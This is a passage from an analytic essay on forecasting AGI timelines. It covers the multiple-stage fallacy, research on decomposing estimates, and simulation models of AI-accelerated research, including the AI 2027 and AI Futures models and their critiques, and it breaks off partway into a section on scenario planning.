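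Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made at least one mistake of this sort. They estimated a 30% chance that war would derail AGI, largely because so much chip production is in Taiwan. But that estimate assumes the earlier steps in the chain have happened, so the world would already have expanded chip production massively, and probably not all in one place. When a commenter raised this, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called it a great criticism and agreed that they had perhaps relied too much on today's distribution of factories.

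Yudkowsky's next premise is that people avoid extreme probabilities. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue about AI risk, gives the example of a claim whose correct probability is 90%. Someone who wants the claim to look unlikely splits it into two dozen parts and asks for the chance of each. Answering 95% every time sounds generous, but it implies an overall probability of 29%. Reaching 90% would require answering 99.6% every time, which anyone who has read about overconfidence will hesitate to do. A motivated sceptic can lower the product further by adding steps.

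The remaining premise is that forecasters leave out other routes to the same outcome. This was Christiano's main objection to the ten-step chain, which he found needlessly "conjunctive", meaning that it requires too many things to hold at once. He compared it to putting the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities exceeds its average at 1 in 32, on the assumption that each quantity must exceed its own average. The true chance is one-half, because a large surplus in one quantity can make up for a shortfall in another. AI development allows similar trade-offs. Very good algorithms could run cheaply on ordinary chips, and a clever enough AI could work through clumsy robots. The effective-compute formula allows for this by adding up the drivers' contributions, so no driver has to meet its own target.

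Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, as the chain rule requires. Christiano answered that conditioning does not help. If the five quantities are independent, the conditional chance of each beating its average is still one-half, and the product is still 1 in 32. The multiplication is correct, but it gives the chance that all five beat their averages, and the question was about their sum. Both sides agreed that they differed most over how fast AI would improve itself. Christiano thought that automated research, which the chain does not include as a step, would radically shorten the time to AGI.

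Another commenter pointed out that the chain includes five events that could derail progress toward transformative AGI but none that could put it back on schedule. The commenter suggested three: an international race to build AGI, breakthroughs made by an expensive early AGI, and a boom in investment. If each has a 5% chance of producing transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the date, there is a 14% chance that at least one does, and the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. The 5% figures may well be too high, because on the original numbers most worlds that miss 2043 miss it by a long way and would need a large speedup to meet it. But 1% for each would still bring the total to about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders granted that they had given no explicit probability to such events and that including them was very reasonable.

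Yudkowsky concluded that multiplying stages is "a doomed methodology". His "egregious" example of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chance that cryonics works (freezing people after death so that a later society can revive them). Kaufman (2016) disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, replying that his probabilities had been conditional all along. For example, he had thought it unlikely that running a simulated person would cost too much, because a society that could scan brains would probably have cheap computers too. He had also looked for other routes and given the main one, physical revival, a probability of less than 0.1%. He had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up, so he was not a motivated sceptic. But he admitted that his first version had too many catch-all categories, which together gave a 75% chance of failure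 for "other reasons".

Kaufman argues more broadly that some outcomes do depend on many things going right, and that people who refuse to list them will be too optimistic. This is the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. A commenter on the dialogue about AI risk described a related mistake, the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", which is the belief that the chain rule is false. According to this commenter, the real errors are treating optional steps as required and conditioning poorly, and a forecaster can avoid both while still multiplying probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered the charge of overconfidence by applying it to the other side, arguing that if several steps are necessary, anyone who thinks AGI likely by 2043 must be very confident about every one of them.

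There is little evidence on whether chains do better or worse than direct guesses. Yudkowsky's case against chains rests on two forecasts, Silver's and Kaufman's, and only Silver's concerned something that has since happened. In support of chains, Kaufman offered conversion funnels, in which a business estimates what share of visitors will click, register and finally pay, and multiplies the shares. He finds that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can measure each of those shares repeatedly, and nobody has measured such rates for the steps towards AGI.

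### What a sound chain needs

The clearest way to see what a chain leaves out is to write down the full probability of a milestone M in terms of one condition A:

P(M) = P(A) × P(M given A) + P(not A) × P(M given not A)

Multiplying along a chain keeps the first term and sets the second to zero, which is right only if M cannot happen without A. A forecaster can test each step by imagining that it fails and asking whether the milestone could still arrive in time. A step that required no war at all would fail this test, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted only wars bad enough to delay AGI beyond 2043. If a step has substitutes, the forecaster can widen it, for instance from "chip production expands massively" to "enough computing power is available from any source", or estimate both terms instead. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a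 forecaster who first guesses 10%, then estimates the outcome's probability with and without a related event and arrives at 13%. The gap shows that the forecaster's beliefs were inconsistent, but not which number is better.

Other people must also be able to tell what each step means. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked Christiano for his own probabilities, he said he could not give any because he did not know what having the "algorithms for AGI" meant apart from the cost of running them. He thought the step about running costs, taken literally, already implied the conclusion, because an AGI must be invented before anyone can run it for $25 an hour.

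Errors compound less in short chains than in long ones. If the right number at every step is 1.2 times the stated one, a ten-step product is about six times too low, while a three-step product is only 1.7 times too low. Checking the later steps as a group also helps. Someone who has multiplied the ten steps could imagine a newspaper from 2040 reporting that AGI works, learns fast and runs cheaply on plentiful chips and robots. If a 62% chance of derailment then seems absurd, the later steps need rechecking.

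### Splitting a quantity

Psychologists have tested decomposition on questions with known answers. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group answered each problem directly, and the other answered a series of smaller questions. One problem was to estimate how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970. Few people have any idea, but many can make a fair guess at the number of families, the share with a Polaroid camera, and the number of packs used per camera each year. People made better estimates when they split the problem, especially where they knew little. Armstrong and colleagues also suggested having people supply the figures and a computer combine them.

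MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic found similar gains in 1988 with similar problems, such as estimating the value of the passenger cars that the United States had imported the year before. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalysed problems from the two earlier studies and found that splitting had improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was both very large and very uncertain, but not on the other six. In new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Splitting again helped when the quantities were very large and uncertain, but it often made the other estimates worse. People have little feel for very large numbers. In a 2001 review of the research, MacGregor advised splitting a problem when you are very uncertain about the answer and otherwise estimating it directly.

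The way errors combine explains this pattern. Suppose that a direct guess at film sales is typically wrong by a factor of ten, while each of five component guesses is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the component errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7, so splitting cuts the error by about half. But if the direct guess is also typically wrong by only a factor of two, splitting more than doubles the error. If all five component guesses are wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, their product is wrong by a factor of 32.

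Splitting a question therefore helps when people know the parts much better than the whole. The Polaroid result may not carry over to the compute needed for human-level AI. That quantity is extreme and uncertain, since Cotra's estimates covered more than 20 orders of magnitude, but she was also deeply unsure about some of the parts, such as how long a model must wait for feedback on its work.

These laboratory tasks differ greatly from forecasts decades ahead in other ways. The experimenters could look up the answers, and they usually supplied the breakdown, which was correct because film sales equal cameras times packs per camera. Researchers have since shown that people can learn to construct their own useful breakdowns, but again for checkable facts. A forecaster of AGI has to guess both the breakdown and the numbers, and the ten-step chain shows how much can go wrong in doing so.

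A timeline forecast needs a range as well as a best guess. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer*, asked people for probability distributions over almanac quantities. Some people gave five points of the distribution directly, and others gave five points for each component of the quantity. Splitting the quantity into components did not improve the accuracy of the distributions or their calibration, which is how often the truth falls inside the stated ranges.

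### Splitting a probability

Forecasters can combine separate estimates into a probability by averaging as well as by multiplying. To estimate the chance of AGI by 2040, a forecaster might consider worlds where investment keeps growing and worlds where it stalls, then weight the estimate for each by how likely that kind of world is. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer analysed mathematically in 1988 how random errors in the separate estimates affect the final probability. Averaging can reduce these errors. For example, if someone's estimates are typically off by ten percentage points and the errors are independent, the average across two equally likely worlds is typically off by about seven points, and the average across four by five.

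Estimating how likely each world is introduces new errors. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2040 is 70% if investment grows and 20% if it stalls. A forecaster who overestimates the chance of growth by ten points then overestimates the final probability by five points. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997), which studies the same kind of averaging for quantities, identifies two things that matter: how informative the conditions are and how precisely people can estimate the quantity under each one. Adding conditions does not help if people are only guessing at each estimate. Don Kleinmuntz also warns in his research summary for the University of Illinois that such judgements are extraordinarily sensitive to how they are obtained.

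Random errors accumulate when probabilities are multiplied. If each of ten conditional probabilities is typically off by a factor of 1.2, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be off by a factor of about 1.8. So when a question can be split either way, a forecaster with noisy judgement does better to average over a few possible worlds than to multiply along a long chain.

Besides random error, splitting a question can push everyone's estimates in the same direction. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein demonstrated this in 1978 with fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to list everything that could make a system fail. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and asked how often each was the cause. People put about 8% of failures in the last branch, "all other problems". Other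 people saw a tree with three of the main branches missing. They should have moved those failures to "all other problems", bringing it to about 47%, but they gave it only 14%. Experienced garage mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing. When the team split one branch in two, people judged it more important.

Readers of any list of routes to AGI, or of obstacles to it, will give too little weight to whatever the list omits, without noticing that anything is missing. The paper's ten-step chain has five rows for derailment and none for a lucky acceleration, an asymmetry that was overlooked until a commenter raised it.

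Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in 1994 with what they called support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some "support", written s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

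If A is a broad description and A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> are separate cases that together make it up, the theory says that

s(A) ≤ s(A<sub>1</sub>) + s(A<sub>2</sub>)

Spelling out the cases reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook, or makes them more vivid, so the total probability people assign tends to rise. Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Philip Tetlock later found similar inflation when he asked experts on world affairs to consider detailed scenarios.

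About 92% of deaths were natural, so splitting that category brought the students' estimate closer to the truth. Unnatural deaths made up about 8% of the total. The students' direct estimate for these was 32%, already far too high, and splitting them into accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes raised it to 53%. Splitting corrects an estimate when people have overlooked real possibilities, but it exaggerates the likelihood of something they already rate too highly.

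The effect on a timeline forecast therefore depends on which side the forecaster lists in detail. Listing wars, pandemics, depressions and regulation separately tends to raise the judged chance that something stops AGI, while listing many routes to AGI tends to raise the judged chance that it arrives. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* calls the second case the reverse of Yudkowsky's complaint, because small overestimates add up across a long list of alternatives. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. Someone who rates each at 5% gets 40%.

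One safeguard is to split both sides of the question and add up the estimates. The students' separate estimates for natural and unnatural deaths total 126%, so some of them must be too high. A forecaster could likewise divide the ways AGI might arrive by 2043, and the ways it might not, into cases that do not overlap, then see how far the total exceeds 100%.

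## Simulation models in which AI speeds up its own development

The effective-compute formula adds a fixed number of orders of magnitude each year. That assumption fails once AI systems do a meaningful part of the research, because each gain in ability then changes how fast the next one comes. In the earlier illustration, compute added 0.70 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms added 0.48, so a gap of six orders took 5.1 years to close. If AI becomes able to double the pace of algorithmic progress halfway across the gap, the first three orders still take 2.5 years, but the last three take 1.8, and the milestone arrives about nine months sooner.

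Nine months is a modest change because AI's help came late and sped up only one driver. To check whether the real effect is that small, a forecaster has to estimate how much AI speeds up research at each level of ability and what holds it back. Simulation models do this in small time steps. At each step, they calculate how much research people and AI can do together, how much the algorithms improve as a result, and how capable that makes the AI at the next step.

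### Putting AI into the research equation

Many of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

dA/dt = R<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1−β</sup>

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used this equation with experiment compute in place of research effort, R. Here, as in their paper, A is algorithmic efficiency, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. R is the number of researchers in Jones's version, but AI modellers calculate it from human researchers, AI systems that do research and the computing power for experiments.

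Research consists of many tasks, so the tasks AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only ten times faster. Experiments impose a similar limit, since even a million AI programmers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Researchers with plenty of labour might get by with smaller or better designed experiments, but nobody knows how much this would help. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and experiment compute to measure how well labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive.

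The loop also slows as ideas get harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume from rough data that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year. If AI then permanently doubled research effort, on top of that growth, algorithms would improve faster only until researchers had used up the easier ideas. Efficiency would eventually be twice what it would otherwise have been, a permanent lead of about seven and a half months at that growth rate. Progress would keep accelerating only if AI's contribution kept growing.

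Tom Davidson built one of the first formal models of this loop in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Like Cotra, he estimated the compute that AGI requires from comparisons with the brain. He divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated the gap in effective compute between AI that can do a fifth of them and AI that can do all of them. As effective compute crosses that gap, AI takes over more tasks, research effort rises, and software and chips improve faster. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Epoch AI later built a similar model, GATE, which predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings.

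Compute grew and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected. The AI Futures Project says that updating for this moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson's forecast therefore had the same kind of error that had made Cotra's dates too late, even though his model included a feedback loop.

### The AI 2027 model and its critic

The AI Futures Project published a simpler simulation alongside its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. It forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. The simulation extended METR's trend in time horizon, measured at 80% reliability, from 15 minutes to the length each forecaster thought the milestone required. Lifland chose ten years and a co-author chose a month and a half. The simulation then shortened the estimated time to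 the milestone to account for AI's help with research.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model. The group paid titotal $500 for the mistakes the critique exposed, and responded in full late that year in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

titotal objected most strongly to the shape of one curve. Lifland gave 45% weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, and all the doublings there could ever be add up to

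4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

after which the time horizon is infinite. An ordinary exponential with the same start would by then have doubled ten times, to 256 hours. The starting horizon does not appear in the sum, so titotal pointed out that AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same date as AI with a horizon of 15 minutes.

The group replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier as the AI's ability grows, not as time passes. This resolves the nanosecond case, but the date still depends heavily on a guess. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months instead of 45. The original simulation treated the 10% as certain, and Lifland later gave it a range.

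titotal also ran the simulation backwards. It implied that in 2022 AI had multiplied the speed of research by about 0.6, as if it had been slowing its developers down. This turned out to be a bug. The code raised the multiplier from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at the milestone along a logarithmic scale, which puts it at 3.06 halfway. Lifland had meant to apply that scale to the multiplier minus one, since a multiplier of 1 means no help at all. Halfway, that gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, and the result never drops below 1 however far back the simulation runs. The correction moved the median nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past better and the exponential curve fit worse, which the group put down largely to luck.

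A more complex version of the model started from the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks. The write-up described a curve fitted to past scores, but titotal found that the simulation did not use this curve and that each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand. The group defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement, but agreed that it had not explained this clearly and conceded that the RE-Bench step had little point. It also apologised for a widely shared graph of the time horizon trend, which came from a separate, simplified calculation that had its own bug.

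The remaining dispute is about whether such a model is worth having. METR's series then had 11 data points, and titotal counted at least nine parameters in the full calculation, far too many for the data to test. The group answered that a forecaster who leaves a factor out of the model will still adjust for it by intuition, and nobody can check that adjustment. When titotal warned against basing life decisions on the model, Lifland replied that someone deciding whether to go to law school is already assuming something about when AGI will arrive.

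That is a good argument for modelling in general, but it does little to support the particular dates. Corrections prompted by two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, and a few the group made on its own, moved the median for the time-horizon version with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Outsiders could find these errors only because the group had published its code.

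### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the earlier simulation with the AI Futures Model. Its inputs are the leading company's expected computing power and number of human staff, both of which grow more slowly in later years. It simulates the company through three stages, using the same equations for each.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. For the simulation, the group defines this milestone as AI that can match the output of the company's human coders working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. The December version estimated how much effective compute this milestone takes by extending METR's time horizon trend to a length that the forecaster judged sufficient. AI helps with coding well before then, but faster coding only partly speeds up research, because the company still has to run experiments.

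During the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, pick informative experiments and learn from the results. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which matters when chips are scarce. Lifland's central estimate in December was that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a typical researcher at the same company. The stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human's taste and can do all the company's AI research. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves.

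The third stage runs from there to superintelligence, which the group defines as AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. In this stage, extra coding ability adds less and less because experiments are the bottleneck. The outcome depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median settings, it does not. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. Progress continues because compute is also growing.

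A single run with median settings doesn't show how uncertain this is, so forecasters use Monte Carlo sampling, running the model many times with values drawn at random from ranges they set. In 38% of Lifland's runs, the doublings get shorter, and taste alone is enough for an accelerating loop. With his settings, the median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030, with a 26% chance that superintelligence follows within a year and a 43% chance that it follows within three years. Lifland then adjusted for what the model leaves out and forecast a median of mid-2032, with a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance within three years.

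Some of the draws are linked, so AI that learns coding quickly in a run also tends to acquire taste quickly. As a result, early dates and fast takeoffs go together. The taste loop is at least as strong as the one in the AI 2027 model in 17% of all runs, and in about 35% of runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo doubts that earlier dates go with faster takeoffs, because AI that arrived later would have much more computing power to use.

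The new equations also corrected a conceptual mistake in the AI 2027 model, which had assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. This ignored that new ideas become harder to find. Correcting the mistake, and assuming less help from AI before the milestone, moved the central run's forecast about two years later. Counting experiment compute as an input added roughly another year.

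The model still leaves out several things that might matter. It assumes that progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and it does not include AI speeding up chip design or manufacture. Until August 2026, it also left out the time needed to train a new model before improved algorithms take effect. Adding that delay made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

### Exponential or superexponential

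The AI Futures Model kept the superexponential curve, with a central estimate that each doubling of the time horizon needs 8% less additional effective compute than the one before. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model predicted an Automated Coder in 2029. Switching to a plain exponential and changing nothing else moved the date to 2034. A plain exponential with a doubling time of about four months, closer to the pace since 2024, gave 2030.

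METR's data are not enough to determine how fast time horizons will grow. When titotal fitted two superexponential curves to the data, each with three adjustable parameters, both matched the past almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon, while the other was still at a few months.

The group therefore relies on theory. METR measures a task by how long it takes people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of compute, the curve must bend upwards at some point. The group also argues that long tasks have more in common than short ones. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes many separate pieces of knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of the same planning and error correction.

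Neither argument shows where the bend begins. Lifland guessed, from his own experience of coding, that it begins somewhere between weeks and months. titotal doubted that longer tasks get easier for today's AI, because it learns from examples and there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones. The faster trend since 2024 could be the start of the bend, though Kokotajlo leaned against that reading. Progress on other benchmarks also sped up, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially, and companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at the time.

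### Three anchors for the Automated Coder

By August 2026 the group wanted a method that depended less on this choice. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs and left the rest of the simulation unchanged.

An advantage of the original anchor, time horizon, is that METR can measure it on a fixed set of tasks. But nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need for a company to prefer it to its human engineers, and Lifland and colleagues are unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough.

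The coding uplift anchor uses the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A forecaster enters today's uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates the level of ability at which AI could do the full range of coding tasks. This assumes that today's growth is informative about the hardest tasks, which AI cannot yet do.

For the revenue anchor, the model extrapolates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue from improvements in its systems, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain. The forecaster has to guess what revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder, and the method doesn't account for changes in profit margins or in how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

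All three authors give uplift the most weight. The uplift value that marks the milestone is clearer than the values for the other two, because uplift already measures what AI contributes to coding work. They also expect uplift to stay close to exponential until shortly before the milestone, so the shape of the curve matters less than it does for time horizon. However, uplift is much harder to measure.

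The three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the settings for each anchor, all three anchors use the same projections of compute and research, and Lifland had seen the results of a simple uplift calculation before choosing his uplift settings.

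### The uplift calculation

That simple calculation needs only three numbers. Engineers who get no benefit from AI have an uplift of 1, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus one. If it doubles at a steady rate, then

months to go = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>((uplift at milestone − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2x now, an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder milestone, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. These estimates put the milestone in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

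The doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The later survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend, and adjusting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought growth had been slower.

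| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32x at the milestone | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 4x now | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.2x now | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 1.04x now | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |

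For a given percentage error, the doubling time affects the wait most. Doubling it doubles the wait, whereas doubling the required value of uplift minus one adds only five months. The guess about the milestone's uplift is therefore the least worrying. Replacing 20x with 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months.

Today's uplift is a bigger problem in practice because the evidence is inconsistent. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported 4x, which is probably too high. Going from the lowest of these estimates to the highest moves the forecast date by more than two and a half years. Small errors at the low end have large effects, since an uplift of 1.04x needs more than two extra doublings to reach even 1.2x.

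### Whether the loop can sustain itself

An Automated Coder would not necessarily set off runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They describe the loop with elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The loop sustains itself if

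return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use Epoch AI's data, in which a tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 ECI points. If algorithms become ten times more efficient, the AI therefore gains about 15 points, but ideas also become harder to find, so keeping up the same percentage rate of progress takes ten times the research effort. Progress accelerates by itself only if those 15 points raise research effort more than tenfold, or roughly 15% per point (slightly more with compounding).

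The middle term is the hardest to estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no direct evidence on it. As a rough check, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. If the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey is correct, productivity rose by 9% per point. A rise of 15% per point would have multiplied productivity by about nine. The true figure is probably below 9%, because the survey probably overestimates the uplift and human labour is only one input to research. With Kokotajlo's figure of 2x uplift, the rise would be about 4% per point.

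So the loop does not yet seem strong enough, but the margin depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the 9% response. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows how large that share is. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing.

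A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% a point, it has about 60% of the strength required to sustain itself, so each improvement leads to another 60% as large, which leads to another 60% as large again, and so on. The total is two and a half times the original improvement. A forecaster who finds that the loop can't sustain itself therefore still can't assume a fixed growth rate.

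A loop above the threshold could also stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by a factor of 100 slightly less than doubles overall efficiency, because the other process still uses as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", since AI helps most where results are easy to check. They also think AI's ability to improve algorithms may accelerate before its ability to do the broader range of work that matters to the economy. In that case, an Automated Coder could arrive long before AGI.

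### What is measured and what is guessed

A trend line shows when a milestone would arrive if everything that drove past progress continued unchanged. A simulation can vary each cause separately to show how the date changes if chip supply slows, AI proves poor at choosing experiments, or a government limits training compute. It can also show which unknown quantity affects the date most and is therefore most worth measuring.

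This flexibility requires many more inputs, and the AI Futures Project says that only some of its inputs are based on data. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same model with different settings and made their own adjustments. Their median dates for the Automated Coder are November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), and their 90th percentiles range from April 2030 to October 2070. All these dates assume that development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown imposed by governments.

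| Parameter | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of staff at leading companies | 2x to 3x a year | Measured, though headcount includes people who are not researchers |
| Computing power for experiments | About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, by one estimate | Estimated for a few companies |
| AI ability gained from effective compute | About 15 ECI points for each factor of ten | Measured, if better algorithms count the same as more compute |
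| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 2.5x to 10x a year for leading models | Inferred, and disputed |
| Coding uplift today | 1.04x to 4x | Measured poorly |
| How well labour can replace experiment compute | Whitfill and Wu's inconclusive estimate | Mostly guessed |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | How fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures | Mostly guessed |
| How much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets | Theoretical arguments and a loose fit to the past | Guessed |
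| Time horizon, uplift or revenue that marks the Automated Coder | None directly | Guessed |
| Share of research spending that goes on running AI | No public data | Unknown outside the companies |

Most of the better-measured quantities are inputs to AI research, but estimates of how much AI adds to that research are guesses. AI companies could fill some of these gaps cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A randomised trial could measure how much researchers gain from a more capable model. Companies could also publish what they spend on running AI for their own research.

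## Scenario planning and its combination with probabilities

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that no government slows AI development. A treaty or a war over Taiwan could delay those dates by years, but forecasters cannot predict either by extrapolating a growth rate. Planners preparing for such events often write scenarios, usually several at once and without assigning probabilities.

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) traces scenario planning to nuclear strategy. After the Second World War, analysts at RAND tried to calculate how best to fight a nuclear war. The best plan under their first model was to send a fleet of old bombers with no bombs on board, because the United States had too little fissile material to arm them. Two nuclear-armed powers had never fought a nuclear war, so the analysts had no record to correct the model with. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND,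 suggested that strategists learn from invented cases instead, and called this "ersatz experience".

Companies took up the idea, most famously Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack's team was writing scenarios by the early 1970s. Peter Schwartz, who later ran Shell's scenario work, and Paul Schoemaker, a business-school professor, turned the practice into procedures that other organisations could follow.

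### The classical procedure

Planners begin with a decision, because it determines which drivers matter. Suppose an education ministry must decide in 2027 how many places on software degrees to fund up to 2032. Its planners list whatever could change the demand for programmers, such as investment in computing power, how much AI speeds up AI research, regulation, the price of AI services and the number of school leavers.

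Next they rank each driver by how much it matters to the decision and how uncertain it is. The number of school leavers is important but hardly uncertain, since everyone who will turn 18 in 2032 is already at school. Wack called such drivers "predetermined elements", and planners put them into every scenario unchanged. From the drivers that are both important and uncertain, the ministry picks investment in computing power and AI's help with AI research. It takes two extreme outcomes for each and combines them into four scenarios.

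| Future | Investment in computing power | AI's help with AI research | Two indicators to watch for by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | The largest training run grows fivefold in a year; a leading developer buys more chips while cutting its research staff |
| Brute force | Keeps growing | Levels off | Developers sharply increase both chip purchases and research hiring; only models with larger training runs set new records |
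| Thrift | Stalls | Keeps growing | A developer matches its best 2027 model with a tenth of the compute; benchmark scores rise as fast as before although developers cancel data centres |
| Standstill | Stalls | Levels off | Developers cancel data centres and yearly benchmark gains halve; two leading developers cut their research budgets |

The planners then write each future as a story. In one technique, "backcasting", they assume that a future has happened and work out what led to it. For Thrift, they might suppose that a recession in 2028 ends the boom in data centres, but that AI already runs experiments well enough for developers to keep improving models on the chips they own. By 2032 capable AI is cheap, small firms use it, and junior programmers struggle to find work. A ministry that watched only investment would have expected AI progress and adoption to slow.

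Once the stories are written, the ministry can test its plans against all four. A fixed number of software places might suit the Brute force scenario but leave thousands of graduates without jobs in Surge. A plan that lets students switch degrees after their first year might work reasonably well in every scenario.

Finally, the planners name indicators that would show which future is arriving. Most observations give evidence about only one of the two drivers. For example, a wave of cancelled data centres fits both Thrift and Standstill, so the ministry would also have to check whether AI keeps improving to tell them apart.

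### Ten endings from nine parameters

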